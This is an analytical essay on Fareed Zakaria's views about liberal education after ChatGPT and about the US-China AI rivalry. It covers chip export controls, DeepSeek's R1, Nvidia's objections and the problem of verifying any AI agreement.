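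Zakaria argued that a liberal education teaches people to write, speak and learn. He put writing first because it "makes you think". People find out whether their ideas are coherent when they have to put them in order on a page. His example was Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, who had senior executives write memos of up to six pages and began meetings with as much as half an hour of silent reading. Speaking means explaining and defending an idea in front of others. Learning how to learn means knowing how to read closely, find sources and test a claim, which should remain useful after a particular job or body of knowledge is out of date.

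Zakaria also made an economic argument, much of which depended on what computers could not yet do. In an interview about the book, he told Miles that America's future depended on mastering how technology interacts with the way people live, which required creativity and "social, political and psychological insight". In a Washington Post column of March 2015, he cited the economist David Autor, who had found that computers were good at tasks with explicit rules and poor at those needing flexibility, judgment and common sense.

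### What changed after ChatGPT

By September 2025, Zakaria was calling students' use of AI "widespread cheating". He suggested on CNN that universities could return to handwritten exams and that professors could use AI to help mark them. Thompson preferred oral exams, in which students would have to defend their ideas. These would test whether a student had done the thinking that writing is supposed to produce.

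Zakaria made a larger concession in January 2026, when he told David Perell on the podcast *How I Write* that AI would at some point probably write his columns better than he could. He named judgment as the skill that would stay scarce. A model can make the best argument for each of six positions, he said, but a person has to decide which is right for the moment and stake a reputation on it. He still thought he arrived at original ideas partly by reading and talking to people, so he could not hand all his research to a machine.

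At Bard he went further and said that rational analysis "may increasingly belong to machines". He urged the graduates to cultivate judgment, wisdom, courage, friendship and trust. He said people would still want humans to teach their children, help them through illness and lead them in a crisis. He adapted the speech into a Post column with a more confident title, *Human intelligence will win out over artificial intelligence*. Between 2015 and 2026, his emphasis shifted from abilities that a college can teach and an employer can test to qualities of character, which are harder to teach and much harder to show in a job application.

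### Will employers still pay for these skills?

The strongest objection comes from Cowen, who interviewed Zakaria in 2024. In a Bloomberg column quoted in *Practicing my handwriting in 1439*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, he predicted that writing well would lose value within five years because AI can improve almost any text. *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang, supports him. In their experiment, 453 college-educated professionals completed writing tasks. Those with access to ChatGPT took 40 per cent less time and graders rated their work 18 per cent higher, with the weaker writers gaining most.

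Good writing has also become a poorer signal of ability. In *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert studied a website where freelancers apply for work. Before chatbots arrived, employers would pay considerably more for someone who had sent a carefully tailored application, but afterwards they would not.

Defenders of the liberal arts reply that someone still has to judge what AI produces. Washington Monthly (2026) argues that people need to assess the originality and rigour of AI's work, and Gilman (2026), in *How To Future-Proof Your Career In The Age Of AI*, expects employers to prize workers who can turn its output into action that others trust. Padhi also told Zakaria that judgment and trust would set leaders apart. This is plausible for people who already have experience, but ThePrint points out that AI now performs many of the tasks through which young people used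 to learn to reason and think independently. If writing makes you think, as Zakaria says, students who leave the writing to a chatbot will have less judgment to offer employers.

The job market may make this worse. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues suggested in 2025 that AI replaces knowledge from books more easily than knowledge from experience, which would explain why older workers in the same occupations had fared better. Employers could value judgment highly and still hire fewer beginners, who need jobs to acquire it. Zakaria's example does not help a new graduate much either. An editor could ask AI to choose among the six columns as well as write them, and it would still lack Zakaria's reputation, which took him decades to build.

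Zakaria told Thompson that the evidence for the financial value of a degree was overwhelming. Thompson agreed that graduates still earned more, potentially $1 million over a lifetime. But that figure is an average for all degrees, based on careers that mostly began before ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence about the liberal arts in particular. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, recent art history graduates had an unemployment rate of 3 per cent in 2023, half that of computer science graduates, but nearly half of the art history graduates were in jobs that did not require a degree.

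### The civic and personal case

A liberal education's value to citizens doesn't depend on what employers will pay for it. Zakaria told Big Think that in ancient Greece rhetoric, history and law were the practical subjects that led to a career, while people studied science as an abstract quest for knowledge. A subject can therefore lose its market value and still be worth studying. Voters who can check a claim and follow an argument are also better protected against the persuasive but less accurate chatbots that Hackenburg and colleagues tested.

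Most of the Bard speech is about the personal value of being human. Zakaria said that people care about art because another person made it, and that a machine can write a love letter but cannot fall in love. He added that the most expensive clothes are often hand-stitched. That shows some buyers will pay for human work, but machines make nearly all clothing, and the luxury trade employs relatively few people. The speech's advice on how to live does not depend on the labour market, but the parents he described in 2015 would be harder to convince that it justifies spending four years and a family's savings on college. In his November 2025 monologue he called for wider access to education but did not say who should pay for it.

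## The rivalry with China, chip controls and international agreement

Zakaria's views on AI and China grew out of his earlier argument about American foreign policy. In *Washington has succumbed to dangerous groupthink on China*, published in March 2023, he compared the first hearing of a new House committee on China to the 1950s. The committee's Republican chairman, Mike Gallagher, had called the Chinese Communist Party an "existential" threat, and members of both parties competed to denounce it.

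The National Interest's *Washington is Suffering from Policy Capture, Not Groupthink, on China* quotes Zakaria calling China the most significant great-power challenger the United States had faced in decades, which he thought was all the more reason for a rational policy. The article also reports a fear that Chinese leaders have their own groupthink, believing that Washington wants to halt China's rise while it still can. American limits on selling chips to China tend to confirm that belief.

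In December 2023 Zakaria published a longer version of his case, "The Self-Doubting Superpower", in Foreign Affairs, which he once edited. The journal summarises it as a warning that both Biden and Trump had built their foreign policies on the false premise that the global order no longer served American interests. Zakaria used AI as part of his evidence that America was strong. In a passage carried by The Knowledge's *The Axis of Upheaval*, he noted that American AI start-ups had attracted $26 billion in venture capital so far that year, about six times as much as China's.

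The following spring he criticised an article by Gallagher and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, who wanted America to win its competition with China rather than manage it. They replied in The Washington Post (2024) that he had caricatured them as seeking something like regime change, which they had explicitly disavowed. They wanted to dissuade China's leaders from trying to prevail in a hot or cold conflict, and they pointed out that Beijing was giving material support to Russia's war in Europe. That support is also the basic reason for keeping advanced chips from China. If Beijing already helps America's adversaries fight, its army's computing power is a security problem, even if the hearings in Washington are overheated.

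### What the controls restrict

Export controls are government limits on selling certain goods abroad. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell China the most powerful AI chips and the machines that make advanced chips. It would usually refuse these licences. It also restricted the help Americans could give Chinese factories in making advanced chips. The rules cover many chips made outside the United States, because factories such as TSMC's in Taiwan depend on American tools and software.

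The department said it wanted to stop China from using advanced computing for weapons, military planning and surveillance. Chips are a convenient target because training a frontier model takes thousands of them, very few companies can make them, and, unlike ideas, they are physical goods that customs officers can stop.

The first version of the rules covered only chips that were fast both at calculating and at exchanging data with other chips, so Nvidia designed a chip for China, the H800, that calculated quickly but exchanged data more slowly. The department closed this gap a year later, but by then Chinese companies had legally bought many H800s. DeepSeek, a young company in Hangzhou, reported using 2,048 of them to train the model that made it famous.

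### DeepSeek and Sputnik

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. R1 works through a problem in steps before answering, and it performed about as well as the best reasoning model OpenAI then offered the public. It is also an open-weight model, so anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. American technology shares fell sharply after the release. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, investors feared that if a Chinese newcomer could match Silicon Valley with weaker chips, Nvidia and the whole American AI industry were overvalued.

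In *DeepSeek has created a 21st-century Sputnik moment*, his column of 31 January, Zakaria compared DeepSeek to the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957 and argued that DeepSeek was "in some ways a much bigger deal". Sputnik came from a government space programme, and few people thought the Soviet economy was more advanced than America's. DeepSeek was a private company that had succeeded cheaply in what he considered the most important technology for the future. He wrote that Americans' assumption of a safe lead "now looks like hubris", although he had cited that lead himself 13 months earlier.

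Others thought the Sputnik comparison was exaggerated. *What Would a ‘Sputnik Moment’ for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, classed it among the most alarmist reactions. The columnist Kenan Malik argued in the Observer that Sputnik was a first for humanity, while DeepSeek had made a cheaper version of something that already existed. Malik is right that nobody in January 2025 had to catch up with China the way Americans had to catch up with the Soviet Union in 1957. But this doesn't refute Zakaria's argument, which was about how widely China's technological strength extends rather than who came first.

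DeepSeek's cost figure of about $5.5 million covered only the final training run of the model underlying R1. The IGCC, a research institute at the University of California, cites outside estimates closer to $100 million that include engineering and other accumulated costs. Zakaria did warn readers that the true cost was unclear, and that DeepSeek might have used American models for training or had covert government help.

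### His two lessons

He drew two lessons from the episode. The first was that open AI systems would probably outperform closed ones over time. On CNN on 2 February, he compared an open system to Lego blocks that come with instructions, and a closed one to a finished Lego structure whose instructions are secret. He expected open models to advance faster because engineers who can see inside a model can improve it.

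Zakaria mistakenly said that DeepSeek had used Llama, an open model from Meta, and Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, to train its own model. DeepSeek built R1 on its own base model, then used R1's output to train smaller versions of Llama and Qwen. The example still shows how openness spreads a discovery, but the discovery spread from DeepSeek to the other models. Nearly two years later, the best models are still closed, although the open ones follow closely.

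Zakaria's support for open models also conflicts with his wish for guardrails. A company that runs a closed model on its own computers can block dangerous requests or withdraw the model. Once a company publishes a model's weights, users can remove the safeguards and nobody can recall the copies. Zakaria praised open models and expressed fear of unregulated AI in the same monologue, but he did not discuss the conflict.

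His second lesson was that constraints can be useful. Chinese engineers restricted to second-tier chips found creative workarounds, he said, and in 2023 Huawei released a phone containing the kind of advanced chip the controls were meant to keep from China. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn and an investor in many AI companies, partly agreed. He compared the controls to running with ankle weights, which may make a runner stronger but doesn't help in the race.

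DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, would probably have sided with Hoffman. Zakaria cited a "fascinating" interview in which Liang described engineers who cared more about research than revenue. But Liang also told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that DeepSeek's problem was the bans on advanced chips and had never been money.

### His two questions

Zakaria also doubted that the United States could stop China from advancing, because sanctions on Russia had shown how porous the world economy is, and because China has millions of software developers and hundreds of strong technology companies. In a passage quoted in CNN's *DeepSeek’s Breakthrough Is More Than a Sputnik Moment* (2025), he asked whether the controls would be worthwhile if they held China back by a year at most, and perhaps by only a few months.

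He listed three drawbacks. China could retaliate by withholding materials that American industry needs. American companies would stop facing their best competitors, and he asked whether Tesla would innovate at the highest level without its strongest Chinese rival. Finally, AI would become the centre of a new arms race.

China retaliated within months. In *China, the United States, and the AI Race*, Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, describes the rules Beijing announced in October 2025 on rare earths, which are metals used in magnets, chips and electric motors. The rules applied to any product, made anywhere, that contained at least 0.1 per cent Chinese heavy rare earths. Froman calls the asymmetry striking, since Washington can deny China current chips while China can make future chips much harder to build. Beijing was also responding to Trump's tariffs, so chip controls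 were not the only cause, but Zakaria had identified a real drawback of them.

The Tesla example is weaker. American tariffs, not chip controls, keep Chinese electric cars out of the United States, and Tesla also competes with Chinese companies in China and Europe. Nvidia would have been a better example, because the controls push its Chinese customers to Huawei.

In the same programme Keyu Jin, an economist at the London School of Economics, told Zakaria that China was better prepared than America for a "divorce". She said that the first Trump tariffs had pushed Chinese companies to find other markets, and that China's share of world exports had since risen. She was talking about trade rather than AI. A Chinese company can sell solar panels to Brazil instead of America, but in 2025 China could not buy a substitute for Nvidia's best chips from any other country.

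### Nvidia's case against the controls

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told Zakaria on CNN in July 2025 that denying chips to China had backfired. He said about half the world's AI developers were Chinese, and that America would lead if they built on American technology, much as it benefits when other countries use the dollar. Zakaria said Bill Gates had told him that the bans were counterproductive because they spurred China to develop its own industry. Huang pointed out that China's limits on rare earths were having the same effect on American companies, and Zakaria concluded that the chip bans must be affecting China in the same way.

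The argument is reasonable, but Huang had billions of dollars in Chinese sales at stake. China was also trying to become self-sufficient long before October 2022. Dan Wang, the author of *Breakneck*, told Zakaria on CNN in October 2025 that the pursuit of self-sufficiency had always been part of the Chinese system and that Xi Jinping had intensified it. If he is right, Beijing would have supported its own chipmakers even if Nvidia had remained free to sell in China, so the controls explain only part of the effort.

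Zakaria pressed Huang on the strongest argument for controls, asking whether American chips might "turbocharge" Chinese weapons. Huang said there was no need to worry, because China's military would never rely on technology that Washington could cut off. Zakaria moved on to another question, although Reuters had reported in January 2024, from procurement records, that Chinese military bodies and state research institutes had bought small batches of banned Nvidia chips.

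### A different race

By October 2025 Zakaria was arguing that the United States and China were pursuing different goals in AI. Zakaria (2025), in *As America fumbles, China races ahead*, wrote that China's leaders had "corrected their course" after a decade of mistakes. In the accompanying CNN monologue, he said that American companies were chasing artificial general intelligence, though few could define it or explain what winning would mean. Beijing wanted AI in logistics, health care, surveillance, drones and robots, where it would raise productivity sooner. Chinese companies were also giving away open models that poorer countries could adapt cheaply, so Chinese technology might come to be used in much of the world.

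Froman cites Zakaria and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, for the observation that Xi often describes AI as "application-oriented". In support, he notes that Chinese factories installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than the rest of the world combined, while American factories installed about 34,000. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, reaches a similar conclusion in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, which contrasts Beijing's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence.

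This describes the Chinese government better than it describes China's leading AI companies. Liang has said that DeepSeek's goal is artificial general intelligence, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced in September 2025 that his company was aiming for superintelligence. Froman leaves open whether China chose its strategy or adopted it from necessity. A country short of advanced chips has good reason to favour small models in factories over large ones in data centres. China's emphasis on applications may therefore be partly a result of the chip controls that Zakaria doubts.

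After spending a week in China in spring 2026, Zakaria returned to the subject in *U.S. volatility is advancing China's long game*. He reported that officials and business leaders there were bewildered and worried by Trump's policies rather than gleeful. In a monologue excerpted by Grabien as *China Has Used the Last Three Economic Shocks to Further Its Dominance*, he said Chinese business leaders still considered America the more innovative economy. He also said China had become central to the physical side of the AI boom by supplying metals, batteries, electrical equipment and cooling systems for data centres. A complete break would therefore slow American AI too.

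Gina Raimondo ran the export controls as Biden's commerce secretary, but when she appeared on CNN in August 2026, she and Zakaria discussed jobs instead. She said that frightened Americans would not adopt AI and that America would not lead the world without adoption, which is close to his point about applications. In December 2024, she had told the Wall Street Journal that trying to hold China back was a "fool's errand" and that out-innovating it mattered more.

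### What the controls have achieved

The best case for the controls rests on how much computing power China has, not on the quality of its best model. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, made this case in *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025). He estimated that Huawei would produce about 5 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2025 and about 2 per cent in 2027, because Nvidia was improving its chips and expanding production faster. On those figures, the controls had not created the Chinese rival Huang feared, one able to replace Nvidia.

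DeepSeek's own work supports McGuire. In its December 2025 paper on the V3.2 model, the company said that the model knew less about the world than the leading closed models because it had been trained with less computing power. IGCC also found that the controls had hurt China's chip industry badly, but with a delay, since Washington can't take back what Chinese companies already own. R1 was therefore a poor test of the policy, because DeepSeek trained it using chips that the first version of the rules had allowed.

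Trump loosened the policy on 8 December 2025, announcing that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China and that the government would take 25 per cent of the revenue. The H200 was a generation behind Nvidia's best chips, which remained banned, but it was far more powerful than anything the company could previously sell there. The decision moved American policy towards Huang's position. It also makes the record since then harder to interpret, because any Chinese progress in 2026 took place under weaker controls.

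China was close behind by the end of 2026. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months. Epoch AI, a research group, found in October that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. Zakaria was about right on the size of the gap when he wrote in January 2025 that controls might keep China "just several months" behind.

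But the size of the gap alone doesn't show whether the controls failed. That depends on how far behind China would have been without them, and it might have been level or ahead. A laboratory short of chips can also stay close to the leaders, even if it can't overtake them, because it takes fewer resources to follow them. It can copy published methods, or train its model on the answers of a better one, as OpenAI accused DeepSeek of doing in January 2025.

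A comparison of the best models also leaves out how many copies each country can run. If two countries have equally capable models, the one with ten times the computing power can run ten times as many copies to write software, do research or search for weaknesses in an enemy's networks. Raschka's comparison excludes the stronger models that leading American laboratories have not released. None of this proves that the controls worked, since American companies might have led anyway because of their money and talent.

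Zakaria's question about whether a few months are worth it therefore depends on what America does with them. He has often wondered whether it matters who gets there first, and Huang told him that in the end it didn't. Hacking is a good counterexample. The organisations that received Anthropic's Mythos early can use a six-month lead to repair their software before anyone can download a model equally good at breaking in. A six-month lead in writing advertisements would be much less valuable.

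### Agreements with China

Zakaria ended his DeepSeek monologue by warning that the two countries were hurtling towards superintelligence, "no holds barred", and would build AI into every military application, including nuclear weapons. He overlooked a November 2024 statement in which Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement had no means of enforcement, but it addressed the nuclear danger he mentioned.

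Zakaria was more hopeful on CNN on 17 May 2026, after Trump visited Beijing. Though he often criticizes Trump's foreign policy, he said Trump might have the right instincts about China. He said the two countries should "compete fiercely" while working together where possible on nuclear stability, AI safety, pandemics and financial crises. He compared this to the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow continued arms control talks even when hostility was intense, because both knew that unmanaged rivalry could end in catastrophe. He also recalled that Henry Kissinger, shortly before he died, told him leaders should remember how nationalist competition led to war in 1914.

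Pottinger, a guest on the programme, drew a different lesson from the Cold War. He said the Soviet Union had used the détente of the 1970s to back insurgencies in Africa and Latin America, until its invasion of Afghanistan ended détente. He could accept a pause in hostilities with China, but he warned Trump against giving it "a leg up on A.I." Jessica Chen Weiss, a China scholar at Johns Hopkins, thought the greater risk was that Trump's erratic behaviour would ruin détente before it had a fair chance. Nobody on the programme said what an agreement on AI safety should contain.

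The main objection to such an agreement is that neither side could tell whether the other was keeping it. The United States and the Soviet Union could count each other's missile silos by satellite, which made the treaties of the 1970s workable. But a model is a computer file that cannot be seen by satellite, and a data centre looks much the same from above whether it is training a dangerous model or storing photographs. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a discouraging precedent because it had no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret weapons programme after signing it.

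Researchers have proposed ways to check. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips occasionally store a fingerprint of the model they are training. The developer would keep a record of the whole training run, and inspectors would examine a sample of chips to see whether the fingerprints matched it. Inspectors would also have to know who owned the chips, so that nobody could train a model on undeclared ones. Tracking ownership would be easier while a few companies outside China make nearly all the best chips, and would get harder if China built a separate supply. Zakaria could fairly count this difficulty among the drawbacks of decoupling.

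Some agreements need little checking. Neither government wants a software error to start a nuclear war, so each has its own reason to keep humans in charge of its missiles and to warn the other about a dangerous accident. A joint limit on frontier models would make Amodei's proposed slowdown easier for American companies to accept, but it is much harder to agree on because a country that secretly broke it could take the lead. Zakaria's Cold War comparison supports talking about both, but the missile treaties worked because each side could count the other's missiles.
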